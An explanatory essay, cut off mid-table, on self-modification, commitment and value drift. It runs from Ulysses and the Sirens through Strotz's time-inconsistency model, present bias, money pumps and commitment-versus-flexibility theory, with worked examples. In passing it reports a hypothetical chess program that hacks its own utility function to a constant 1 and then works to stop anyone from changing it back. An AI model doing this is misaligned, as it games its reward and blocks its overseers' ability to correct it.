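# Self-modification, commitment and value drift: how an agent can govern a future self whose goals it does not fully control

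## What does it mean for an agent to change itself?

Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes its own later preferences, policy, beliefs or decision procedure. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study self-modification because an agent capable of it has to decide what its future self will be like, and that decision can go wrong in two ways. In the commitment problem, the future self declines to carry out a plan that the present self had good reason to make. In value drift, the future self comes to want different things without anyone having chosen the change.

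### Ulysses and the Sirens

The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, here in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier listeners. She tells him to have his crew plug their ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song, they should tie him upright to the mast, and if he begs them to untie him, they should add more rope. He passes the orders on. When the ship comes within earshot of the island, the Sirens promise that whoever listens will go home wiser. Ulysses signals with his eyebrows for the crew to release him, but two of them pull the ropes tighter. Once the song has died away, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

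Before the song, Ulysses wants to hear it and then sail home, but he knows that during the song he will want to stay, and will stay if he is free to. He faces the commitment problem because he would benefit from making sure that he later does something he will then prefer not to do. The ropes are a precommitment because they remove a future option so that his present plan succeeds. They also let him hear the song. Dickinson College Commentaries, an online commentary on classical texts, describes Circe's advice as a way of experiencing the Sirens' power without penalty.

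But the ropes did not change what Ulysses wanted. While the song lasted he wanted to stay, and only the ropes stopped him. Earlier in the voyage, some of his men had undergone a purer form of value drift. They ate the lotus among a people who meant them no harm and lost all desire to go home. Unlike Ulysses, they had given no earlier order for anyone to enforce. Ulysses dragged them weeping to the ships and tied them under the benches.

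Commitment problems also arise when an agent's values have not drifted. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) argued that people will abandon their own best plans even when their tastes develop exactly as they expected.

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, moves the story to a bar called the Sirens, which Ulysses passes on his way home to dinner with Penelope. He may keep preferring to go home, in which case he doesn't need to decide anything in advance. He may foresee weakness of will, where his friends call and he goes in against his own judgment at that moment. Or he may foresee that his preferences will change, so that going in will be what he most wants and, on the orthodox theory of rational choice, the rational thing to do. This last case is the hard one because his later reasoning will contain no mistake.

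An agent that foresees a change in itself does not always have reason to prevent it. Verbeek also describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has seen slightly older boys change their minds and expects that he will too. This counts as drift because Mark did not choose the change, but he has no reason to distrust his judgment at sixteen, and so no reason to prevent it. Ulysses does distrust his later judgment. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The later Ulysses may be better informed, since the Sirens offer knowledge and he had not yet heard their song when he gave the order to bind him. The best evidence for trusting his earlier judgment is the heap of bones left by the Sirens' previous victims.

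### Preferences, policies and decision theories

An agent prefers A to B when it wants A more than B. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. Many economists have treated them as shorthand for the choices themselves. That view is awkward when preferences change, because redescribing behaviour cannot explain why it changed.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more strongly. Under uncertainty, the agent calculates the expected utility of an action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. She estimates her chance of admission at 40 per cent and assigns a utility of 20 to getting in, −10 to wasted effort and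 0 to not applying.

Expected utility of applying = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

Since 2 is more than 0, she should apply. She should stop wanting to if her chance of admission falls below one third.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as hitting back when cheated. A policy is more complete, because it specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might face. Circe's instructions that the crew row on, and tighten the ropes if Odysseus begs, are part of a policy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a history as the sequence of the agent's past actions and what it perceived after each, and a policy as a function from histories to next actions. On this definition, a program that learns from experience does not thereby change its policy. The policy already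 specified what the program would do after every possible sequence of experiences, so learning is part of carrying it out.

A decision theory is a rule that selects an action given beliefs and a utility function. One such rule is "Maximise expected utility". Another is "Pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad". Under the second rule, the same student, with the same beliefs and utilities, stays at home, because the worst outcome of applying is −10 and the worst outcome of not applying is 0.

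### What an agent can change

Suppose the student suspects that she will later apply for bad reasons, and wants to prevent that today. She can work on five things.

| What she changes | What becomes of the decision |
|---|---|
| Her options | She lets a compulsory entrance test go by. Only "not apply", worth 0, is left. |
| Her incentives | She promises a friend a forfeit worth 3 if she applies: 2 − 3 = −1. |
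| Her policy | She adopts the rule "do not apply, whatever happens". She no longer does the sum. |
| Her utility function | She comes to value admission at 10 instead of 20: 0.4 × 10 − 6 = −2. |
| Her decision theory | She judges actions by their worst outcomes: −10 against 0. |

Strictly speaking, an agent modifies itself only when it changes its policy, utility function or decision theory, because these changes alter the later self. A missed test or a forfeit instead changes the situation that the later self will face.

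People restrict their own options more often than one might think. Strotz called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people", with marriage as a possible exception. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, lists four methods. People remove options, make them more burdensome, delay access to them, or keep themselves from knowing that they exist. The last method works on beliefs, and the wax in the ears of Ulysses' crew comes close to it. Elster's formal definition of binding, as Verbeek reports it, requires the agent to act now so that its later alternatives are a proper subset of those it would otherwise have had. Binding must also be easier and take fewer resources than doing the right thing later unaided. An artificial example is a program that can switch to any policy on a list. Everitt and colleagues note that cutting the list to a single entry leaves an ordinary agent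 that cannot modify itself.

Incentives discourage an option without removing it. A smoker who tells her friends that she has quit will feel some embarrassment if she smokes again. The designer of an artificial agent could likewise write a penalty for self-modification into its utility function. Everitt and colleagues consider such a penalty but note that some changes are useful, such as one that makes the program run faster while it behaves in essentially the same way, and that it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only the useful changes.

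A person changes her policy when she resolves to walk past the bar whatever her friends shout. Everitt and colleagues give examples with artificial agents, including a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The rover example shows that an agent can alter its later policy without meaning to improve anything.

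Strotz gives an example of a changed utility function in a child whose parents train him in thrift so thoroughly that he no longer even prefers to spend early. An artificial example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its own utility function to a constant 1. It then rates every position as perfect, and all it has left to do is stop anyone from changing the function back.

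An observer could not tell from an agent's behavior whether it had a new utility function or a new policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for an agent that cannot modify itself, any policy is the best one under some utility function, namely one that gives the highest score for doing whatever the policy prescribes. The two changes can still differ in how the agent evaluates plans, since an agent with a new utility function may judge its further plans, including further changes to itself, by the new standard.

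Changes of decision theory are the rarest of the five and the hardest to illustrate. Strotz describes a person who has learned to plan consistently but whose tastes are as impatient as ever. He chooses by a different rule, though he still occasionally splurges or binges out of impatience. Verbeek describes someone who starts to count his own past decision as a reason for acting, where before he weighed only the merits of the bar and of dinner.

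The nearest artificial case is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its source code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that has been built, which tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. The system combines the part that performs tasks and the part that edits code into one editable program, so it can also rewrite its own procedure for making changes. Over successive versions it added a persistent memory and a way of tracking its performance, and these improvements carried over from reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to grading mathematics. This falls short of adopting a new decision theory in the philosopher's sense, because the program changed how it looks for improvements but the researchers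 kept the scoring fixed.

### New tastes or new information?

Two different events could stop the student from applying. She might learn that her chance of admission is only 30 per cent, which makes the expected value of applying 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1. Or she might stop caring so much about getting in. The bad news changes only a derived preference, one that rested on a belief about what applying would bring. If she cares less about getting in, a fundamental preference has changed, one that does not rest on beliefs about what else the preferred thing will bring. Value drift concerns only fundamental preferences.

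Information can also cause a fundamental change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all taste for company. The news caused the new preference without justifying it. The same test applies to Ulysses. If the Sirens had told him something that made staying worthwhile by his own earlier standards, his wish to stay would have been a derived preference, and tying him to the mast would have been a mistake.

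Some economists have denied that fundamental preferences change, or at least that anyone needs to assume they do. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They argued on methodological grounds that economists should hold tastes fixed, because attributing new behaviour to a new taste ends the search for a change in prices or incomes that could explain it.

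They applied this to the cases that seemed hardest for them to explain. One is that people who hear good music come to want more of it. On their account, the listener has always wanted music appreciation, which he produces with time and skill. Listening builds his skill, so an hour yields more appreciation than it used to. The effective price of appreciation falls, and he consumes more of it with the same tastes. A heroin user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces his capacity to produce it later, so its effective price rises and he gets less of it. If his demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price, he still takes more and more heroin.

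Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis of constant tastes allows no direct proof and asked readers to judge it by its results. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model with constant tastes may fit the behaviour even if the tastes changed. Heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences are realised, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. Positing a hidden commodity called euphoria is also not obviously less ad hoc than positing a change of taste. The reply seems right insofar as it blocks a general denial that tastes change. The older view is still useful as a reason to check for a new fact or a new price before calling any change drift.

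Economists have since become more willing to model changing preferences. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who adopt worldviews that then shape how they judge their experiences. But the phrase "changing utility functions" can still mislead. According to Shefrin (2025), economists who use it typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, for example by putting a task off until tomorrow and then putting it off again. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which the best plan made now is no longer best later, even though the person has learned nothing new. It is part of the commitment problem and need not involve value drift.

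### Three ways of not choosing one's goals

Choosing a goal reliably is harder than choosing a meal, and for three separate reasons.

An agent did not choose the goals it has now. Strotz supposed that most people are "born" with a tendency to overvalue the near future, which parents and social pressure then modify. Zhang and colleagues built a program that can rewrite its own code, but they picked its tasks and decided what would count as success. To choose its own goals, an agent would need some goal to choose by, and it is not clear where that goal would come from.

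An agent's goals may also change without the agent intending it, as they did for the men who ate the lotus and as they will for Mark. This raises the questions of whether an agent would protect its present goals if it could, and how its goals might drift even if it inspected every change and found each one acceptable. Pelc's puzzle about the shipmates also arises here in a general form. When an agent's goals are going to change, should the earlier or the later self's preferences decide what to do now?

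Finally, a deliberate change may miss its target. A parent who tries to change a child's taste for spending may teach only a habit, and the child may still go on spending binges later. Zhang and colleagues test the modified versions that their system produces, and favour those that score well when choosing which to modify next, because a program's attempt to improve itself can leave it worse or unable to run. This risk affects whether an agent can gain by giving itself different preferences, whether it would replace its own decision theory, and whether it can prove that its successor (the later version of itself, or a new agent it builds to act in its place) deserves its trust.

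The commitment problem can arise even for an agent that chose its own goals, kept them, and achieved everything it aimed for, because the plan it thought best yesterday may no longer appeal to it today. We can take the agent's goals as given and still ask why this happens, when the benefits of binding itself outweigh the drawbacks, and whether it can keep to a plan without binding itself. These questions become harder when the goals are also in doubt. Ulysses could order his crew to ignore his later pleas only because he was sure they should obey his earlier self.

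## Why do agents abandon their own best plans?

An agent can abandon its best plan because it values rewards less the further away they are. In Strotz's 1955 model, this can produce dynamic inconsistency even without risk or uncertainty.

### Strotz's model

Strotz considered a person who must spread a fixed stock of something over a known period, like a sailor rationing fresh water on a voyage. Drinking an amount cₜ on day t gives the sailor utility u(cₜ), and each extra cup adds less utility than the one before. On any day τ, he values a plan by multiplying each day's utility by a weight λ, which depends on how far that day is from τ, and adding up the results.

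Value of a plan on day τ = the sum over all days t of λ(t − τ) × u(cₜ), where λ(0) = 1

The best plan divides the water so that each day's last cup has the same weighted value. Days with lower weights therefore get less water.

Suppose he follows this plan for ten days and then reconsiders it. He has exactly as much water left as he expected, and he enjoys a cup as much as he expected. But day 11 is now one day away instead of eleven, so its weight has changed, and so have the weights of all the other days. He is free to make a new best plan with the new weights, and it may differ from the old one.

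When will the two plans agree? On day 0, he weighs day τ against some later day t in the proportion λ(τ) to λ(t). When day τ arrives, he weighs the same two days in the proportion 1 to λ(t − τ). He can be certain of confirming his earlier plan, whatever his options, only if the two proportions are equal:

λ(t) / λ(τ) = λ(t − τ), or λ(t) = λ(τ) × λ(t − τ)

Let k be the weight he puts on a reward one day away. The equation then gives λ(2) = k × k = k², λ(3) = k² × k = k³, and in general λ(t) = kᵗ. This is exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. It is also sufficient for consistency, because as each day passes, the weights of all the remaining days grow by the same factor, 1/k, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Strotz proved the result in continuous time and called this the "harmony case".

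Strotz's theorem restricts only the part of a date's weight that depends on its distance from the present, so people can still value some dates more than others. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason doesn't get stronger as the date approaches. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) gives a more general condition, that the relative weights of any two future dates must stay the same as the planning date advances.

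An agent that discounts exponentially each day can still abandon its plans if its discount rate changes. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes Menahem Yaari's example of an "appetite-arousing cake". The eater makes each plan using a constant discount rate, but every bite makes him more impatient. If he does not foresee this, he finishes the cake sooner than he ever planned to.

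### Present bias

Experiments suggest that most people do not discount exponentially. Someone may prefer $1 today to $2 tomorrow, but prefer $2 in 26 days to $1 in 25 days. An exponential discounter would make the same choice in both cases, because the second reward comes one day after the first in each. Shefrin reports that a hyperbolic formula has fitted experiments on both people and animals:

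Present value = reward / (K + α × delay)

Here K and α are constants. Under this formula, one extra day of delay matters a lot when the reward is close and very little when it is far off.

Economists often use a simpler approximation called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968. The weights on today, tomorrow and the days after are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, .... Here δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β applies once to every day after today. If β is less than 1, the agent has a present bias.

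Suppose an agent's utility equals the amount it receives, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so it values every future reward at half its face value, however distant. On day 10, it will choose between receiving 60 that day and 100 on day 11.

| When it considers the choice | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Day 10 | 60 | 50 |

On day 0 the agent prefers to wait for the 100, but on day 10 it prefers to take the 60. The hyperbolic formula with K = α = 1 produces the same reversal, about half a day before the 60 becomes available. An exponential discounter compares 60 with 100k on every day, so it either always prefers to wait or never does. Present bias does not overturn every plan. If the later reward were 200, the agent would value it at 100 on day 10 and would wait.

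A naive agent does not foresee the reversal, so it spends ten days expecting to receive 100 and then takes 60. A sophisticated agent knows from the start that it will take the 60, but if it cannot act on that knowledge before day 10, it still ends up with 60.

Suppose someone sells a device on day 0 that forces the agent to wait. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 20 for it immediately, which is the difference between 50 and 30. If the payment came out of the 100 on day 11, it would agree to pay up to 40, because on day 0 it values that money at half. The naive agent would pay nothing, since it expects to wait anyway. The day-10 self would pay up to 10 to escape the device, so a day-10 penalty for not waiting must exceed 10 to guarantee that the agent waits.

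### Planning around a later self

Foresight matters more when the agent has an earlier choice to make. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* works through an example that the economist Peter Hammond gave in 1976, in which a person decides whether to try an addictive drug. The person would most like to take the drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer continuing to stopping.

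A naive person starts taking an addictive drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person sees that he would not stop, so he can only choose between addiction and never starting, and he never starts. A resolute person would start and then stop because that was his plan, if people can do that.

Strotz called the sophisticated approach "consistent planning". The agent rejects every plan it would not carry out and picks the best of the rest. Shefrin points out that this can produce odd choices. If the drug could be taken only briefly, so that addiction was impossible, the sophisticated person would start. Adding the option of addiction makes him abstain, even though he doesn't choose that option. No single ranking of abstinence, brief use and addiction could explain both choices.

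The same reasoning works for longer problems if we treat the agent on each day as a separate player in a game. Each player decides how much of what it inherits to consume and leaves the rest to the next. We can solve the game by working backwards from the last player, who consumes everything. The player before it knows this and chooses accordingly, and so on back to the first day. Economists call the solution a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, after Strotz and Robert Pollak. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player does the best it can from its own position, given what the later players will do.

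Strotz thought that a sophisticated person would behave like an exponential discounter whose discount rate equalled the person's own rate at the present instant. Pollak objected in 1968 that a person who foresees his later behaviour should take all of it into account, not just how he discounts the next instant. He gave a counterexample in which utility is the logarithm of consumption.

Suppose our agent has logarithmic utility and 120 units of food to eat over three days, again with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On day 1, it gives the three days weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With logarithmic utility, it divides the food in proportion to these weights, so its best plan is to eat 60, 30 and 30 units. On day 2, the weights on the two remaining days are 1 and 0.5, so the agent eats two thirds of the remaining 60 units. That is 40 units instead of the planned 30, which leaves 20 for day 3.

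The naive agent does this. The sophisticated agent knows on day 1 that its day-2 self will eat two thirds of whatever is left, but it still eats 60 on day 1 and ends up with the same 60, 40 and 20. With logarithmic utility, the day-2 self's behaviour lowers the value of the plan without changing the best amount to eat on day 1.

An observer who saw only these meals could not tell that the agent's preferences had changed. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, show that in cases like this one a single, unchanging utility function would produce the same behaviour. Here that function would give the three days fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

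### Does foresight make an agent save more?

A present-biased agent doesn't always save more once it understands its bias, as the logarithmic example shows. Governments therefore can't always encourage saving by telling people about their own inconsistency. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, worked out when understanding the bias does increase saving.

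They used a family of utility functions with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly the agent dislikes uneven consumption over time:

u(c) = c^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

When θ = 1, the logarithm replaces this formula. They proved that the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive agent in every period if and only if θ is at least 1. The shape of the discount function affects the size of the difference but not its direction. The result holds even for an agent biased towards the future.

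Applying their formulas to our 120 units of food gives the following amounts for day 1:

| θ | Naive agent eats | Sophisticated agent eats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 49.7 | 49.3 |

A sophisticated agent foresees that its day-2 self will be greedy. That self will divide any saved food badly, which is a reason to eat more now, but it will also leave day 3 lean, which is a reason to save more. When θ is high, the agent cares a lot about avoiding a lean day, so the second reason outweighs the first. Groneck and colleagues warn that this explanation is incomplete, because the theorem compares the sophisticated agent with a naive one, whose consumption also depends on its discounting.

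The differences in the table are small, but Groneck and colleagues find that they can be large in longer simulations with plausible values of θ. The theorem also depends on each self consuming a share of its wealth that does not vary with how wealthy it is. With risky wages or limits on borrowing, the share does vary, so today's self can change the share that tomorrow's self consumes by leaving that self richer or poorer. We therefore can't conclude that teaching people about their present bias will generally make them save more.

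### When every self loses

The sophisticated agent's plan has a more serious defect. Compare three ways of eating the 120 units when utility is logarithmic:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan as seen on day 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| What the agent actually does | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| An alternative | 55 | 35 | 30 |

All three selves prefer the alternative to what the agent does. The day-1 self values it at 7.49 against 7.44, the day-2 self values it at 5.26 against 5.19, and the day-3 self gets 30 units instead of 20. But the agent cannot reach the alternative by foresight alone. If the day-1 self ate only 55, the day-2 self would eat about 43 of the remaining 65, and the day-1 self would be slightly worse off than if it had eaten 60. Each self would give something up if it could rely on the next to do the same.

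Shefrin proves that this is a general feature of hyperbolic discounting. There is always another plan, with less consumption on every day before the last, that all the selves prefer to the consistent one. Hammond's drug example can have the same defect. If the person, once he has started, would rather stop than never have started, then both selves prefer starting and stopping to abstaining, but the sophisticated person abstains.

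Before deciding whether to start, the earlier self needs to know what the later self will do if it is indifferent between stopping and continuing. A cautious agent could assume that the later self will choose whichever option the earlier self likes less. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argued that subgame perfection is too weak to settle what a consistent planner should do and proposed a stricter condition.

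### Exploiting an agent that changes its mind

A trader can profit from an agent whose preferences reverse. Suppose our agent starts with a claim to 60 on day 10. On day 0, the trader offers to swap it for a claim to 100 on day 11 and charges a fee of 5. A naive agent accepts, because it values the new claim at 50 and the old one at 30. On day 10, the trader offers to swap the claims back for another fee of 5. The agent accepts, because it now prefers 60 today to 100 tomorrow. It ends up with its original claim and has paid 10 in fees. Both the day-0 self and the day-10 self would rather it had never traded. The trader could have charged almost 20 for the first swap and almost 10 for the second.

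Economists call such a series of trades a money pump or Dutch book. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will swap back on day 10, so it refuses the first trade unless the trader also makes the second one impossible.

But foresight does not protect an agent from every loss of this kind. Selden and Wei discuss an example by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv in which a sophisticated agent gives up wealth voluntarily. On day 1, the agent cares only about how much it will consume on day 3. On day 2, its utility is:

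ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1

Suppose α is 0.5, all prices are 1, and the agent has 1 unit of wealth. If it leaves the whole unit to its day-2 self, that self will consume it all on day 2. If it leaves only half a unit, the day-2 self will save all of it for day 3. Consuming the other half on day 1 would reduce the day-2 self's desire to save, so the day-1 self does best by throwing that half away or letting a trader take it. Both selves would prefer to keep the whole unit and consume it on day 3, but the day-2 self would not carry out that plan.

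The example requires unusual day-2 preferences, in which the value of consuming on one day depends on consumption on other days. Laibson and Yariv proved in 2007 that money pumps cannot occur in a competitive market if agents know current and future prices, those prices stay fixed, and each self values each day's consumption separately. Selden and Wei found that the second kind of agent in our food example, whose behaviour fits a single unchanging utility function, is also safe from money pumps in such a market. Neither result applies to a naive agent that deals privately with a trader who sets a new price for each exchange.

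### A mistake or a conflict?

In Strotz's view, the agent that takes 60 on day 10 need not be irrational. He saw "nothing patently irrational" about a person in conflict with himself over time, as long as the person takes the conflict into account. He compared such a person to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each year the oldest living brother decides how to divide the income, then dies at the end of the year, and the next brother takes over. Each brother favours different members of the family, and none of them is making a mistake when he changes his predecessor's plan.

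Many economists have treated one self as the real one, but Krügel and Uhl (2023) point out in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* that economists do not always choose the same self. They usually side with the self that made the plan when they attribute a reversal to present bias, but with the self that experiences the result when they attribute it to a change in the person's state, such as hunger.

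Krügel and Uhl discuss an experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack to eat a week later. The researchers varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose and whether they would be hungry when the snack arrived. A week later, the researchers pretended to have lost the list and asked everyone to choose again. Workers whose hunger had changed between the two choices were more likely to switch. Read and Van Leeuwen concluded that the workers had made a mistake when planning, by assuming they would want the same thing a week later. But a theorist of present bias would say that a worker who plans to eat an apple and then picks a chocolate bar makes his mistake when he picks the chocolate.

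Krügel and Uhl argue that an outsider can rarely tell which description is correct, so an adviser who wants to intervene can pick whichever one makes the choice he dislikes look like a mistake. They prefer to treat the reversal as a conflict between selves, without presuming that either has the true preferences. Shefrin also describes a conflict, but between a "planner" and a "doer" that are active at the same time. He thinks this fits the evidence on human decisions better than a game between successive, fully rational selves.

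Krügel and Uhl are right that a reversal alone does not show which self is mistaken, but we can still criticise some behaviour without taking sides. A naive agent wrongly predicts what it will do, which is a mistake whichever self we favour. Eating 60, 40 and 20 is a bad outcome because every self prefers an available alternative. But when a sophisticated agent takes 60 instead of waiting for 100, it has predicted its behaviour correctly, and its two selves disagree about which outcome is better.

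To decide such cases, Strotz suggested trusting a person's choice between two future dates when neither is close, and being wary of choices that offer something immediately but have drawbacks later. This rule favours the day-0 self, which gives days 10 and 11 equal weight. The day-10 self could object that patience is easy for the day-0 self, which doesn't have to wait.

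## When should an agent bind its future self?

The examples so far made binding look better than it usually is, because the agent learned nothing between making its plan and abandoning it. A commitment that restrains a later self whose values have drifted equally restrains one who has learned something new. Someone who locks up her savings until December cannot spend them on impulse in August, but she also cannot spend them on an operation she did not expect to need.

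### What binding is worth

Suppose an agent makes a plan and expects to depart from it in two kinds of case. With probability 0.2 its values will drift, and departing will lose it 10 by its present standards. With probability 0.1 it will learn something new, and departing will gain it 15 by the same standards. Otherwise it will keep to the plan. A device that removes every other option prevents both kinds of departure:

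Value of binding = 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5

If the penalty for using the device is more than 0.5, the agent should not bind itself. Small changes in the probabilities reverse the answer even when there is no penalty.

| Probability of drift | Probability of new knowledge | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
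| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

With these stakes, binding is worthwhile only if drift causes more than 60 per cent of the departures. In the first row, it causes two thirds of them. A long record of broken plans is not enough to justify binding, because an agent that breaks its plans twice as often, for the same mixture of reasons, doubles its gain or loss from binding but does not turn a loss into a gain.

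The agent could also penalize itself for departing. The effect then depends on how much each later self wants to depart. Suppose the drifted self would accept a penalty of up to 6 and the informed self up to 15. A penalty of 8 stops the drifted self, while the informed self still departs and gains 7 after the penalty. This penalty is worth 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.2, which is better than complete binding. But if the drifted self would accept a penalty of up to 20, it departs too, so the penalty prevents nothing and is worth −0.3 × 8 = −2.4.

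### When more options are better

Economists first worked out the two sides of this trade-off separately. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied an agent that chooses a menu today and one item from it later. He assumed that adding items never makes a menu worse. He also assumed that if adding certain items doesn't improve a menu, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't help either.

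Kreps proved that an agent with such preferences acts as if it were unsure of its own future tastes. It values a menu by taking the best item under each taste it might have and adding up the results:

Value of menu A = sum over possible tastes s of the highest u(x, s) for any item x in A

A diner is booking a restaurant for next week and thinks she is equally likely to want fish or steak. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A fish restaurant is therefore worth 7 to her on average, as is a steakhouse, but a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. If she already knew which dish she would want, the restaurant serving both would be worth no more to her than the one serving that dish.

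In Kreps's theorem, an observer infers the diner's possible tastes from the menus she picks, so she doesn't have to describe them. However, several different lists of tastes could explain the same picks. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) enriched the choices available to the agent and showed that the list is then essentially unique. Kreps also assumed that extra items never hurt, so an agent that satisfies his assumptions would never want a rope, even a free one. The 2001 paper dropped that assumption, so an agent could want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others.

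### When fewer options are better

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes the opposite case. In the morning, a diner prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She might choose a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and resist the hamburger.

They made three standard assumptions about how she ranks menus of lotteries: her ranking is complete and consistent, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same third menu does not change their order. Their fourth assumption is new and they call it Set Betweenness. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the combined menu lies somewhere between them. They proved that a ranking satisfies all four assumptions if and only if it follows this formula:

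Value of menu A = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is how much she would value an item if it were the only one on offer, and v is how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the item with the highest u + v. Self-control takes effort equal to the v of the most tempting item minus the v of the item she picks.

Let the vegetarian dish have u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 4 and v = 3. Her lunch is worth 10 if only the vegetarian dish is on offer and 4 if only the hamburger is. If both are on offer, she picks the vegetarian dish because its u + v is higher (10 against 7), but resisting the hamburger lowers the value of her lunch by 3, to 7. If her craving is stronger, with v = 8 for the hamburger, she picks the hamburger (12 against 10). The menu with both dishes is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

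With the weaker craving, the vegetarian restaurant is worth 3 more to her even though she eats the same lunch in either place. Someone who looked only at what she ate would conclude that the restriction did nothing. The earlier calculation also left out this benefit because it gave binding no value when the later self keeps to the plan. If the effort of resisting temptation were equivalent to a loss of 1 in those cases, which are 70 per cent of the total, and the device removed the temptation, binding would be worth 1.2 instead of 0.5.

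A diner who is unsure whether she will want fish or steak violates Set Betweenness, because she prefers the combined menu to either of its parts. Gul and Pesendorfer mention others who violate it, such as someone who finds a long list of temptations harder to resist than any one of them.

Binding may benefit the hungry diner as a whole, or it may benefit her morning self at the expense of her lunchtime self. In Strotz's model the two selves disagree, so removing an option can never be a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that their diner's preferences never change, and that she would be better off at every moment if nobody had offered her the hamburger. But in a later paper, *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), they concede that both accounts fit the same behaviour when nobody could resist the temptation. They prefer their own because it gives a single answer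 about welfare. That is convenient for economists, but I don't think it is evidence that binding benefits the lunchtime self.

The 2005 paper is more useful for finding out what an agent expects of itself. If someone prefers menu A to a menu combining A and B, but likes the combined menu exactly as much as B alone, she must expect to choose from B. An observer can check such expectations by removing from each menu the items she doesn't later choose. If her ranking of the menus stays the same, she has predicted her choices correctly. The check works only if resisting temptation takes no effort, because the diner with the weaker craving wants the hamburger off the menu even though she correctly expects not to order it. Ahn and Sarver give a related condition for agents that are unsure of their future tastes, comparing the tastes implied by their choice of menu with those implied by their later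 choices. This comparison can also identify an agent that completely overlooks a taste it will turn out to have.

### The best mix of rules and discretion

Most agents expect both temptation and news. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which options such an agent should remove.

Their saver has a fixed sum to divide between spending c now and keeping k for later. Before she spends anything, she learns how badly she needs money now, which they represent by a number θ with an average of 1. Her earlier self wants her to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the utilities of spending now and later. When she chooses, she will maximise θU(c) + βW(k), and if β is less than 1 she will spend too much by her earlier standards. The earlier self knows β and the range of possible needs, and can rule out any division of the money, but must do so before learning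 θ.

Two assumptions make this a hard problem. Only the later self observes θ, so nobody can write a contract that permits spending only when the need is real. The saver also cannot buy insurance that moves money from times of low need to times of high need. She should keep every option if there is no temptation, and remove all but one if there is no uncertainty about θ.

Amador and colleagues proved that when needs vary continuously up to some maximum, the best set of options always includes a minimum level of saving that constrains the saver when her needs are highest. Suppose she has 90, both utilities are logarithmic, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Their formulas then give a minimum saving of 40, so she can spend at most 50.

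| Need (θ) | Spending the earlier self wants | Spending if free | Spending under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
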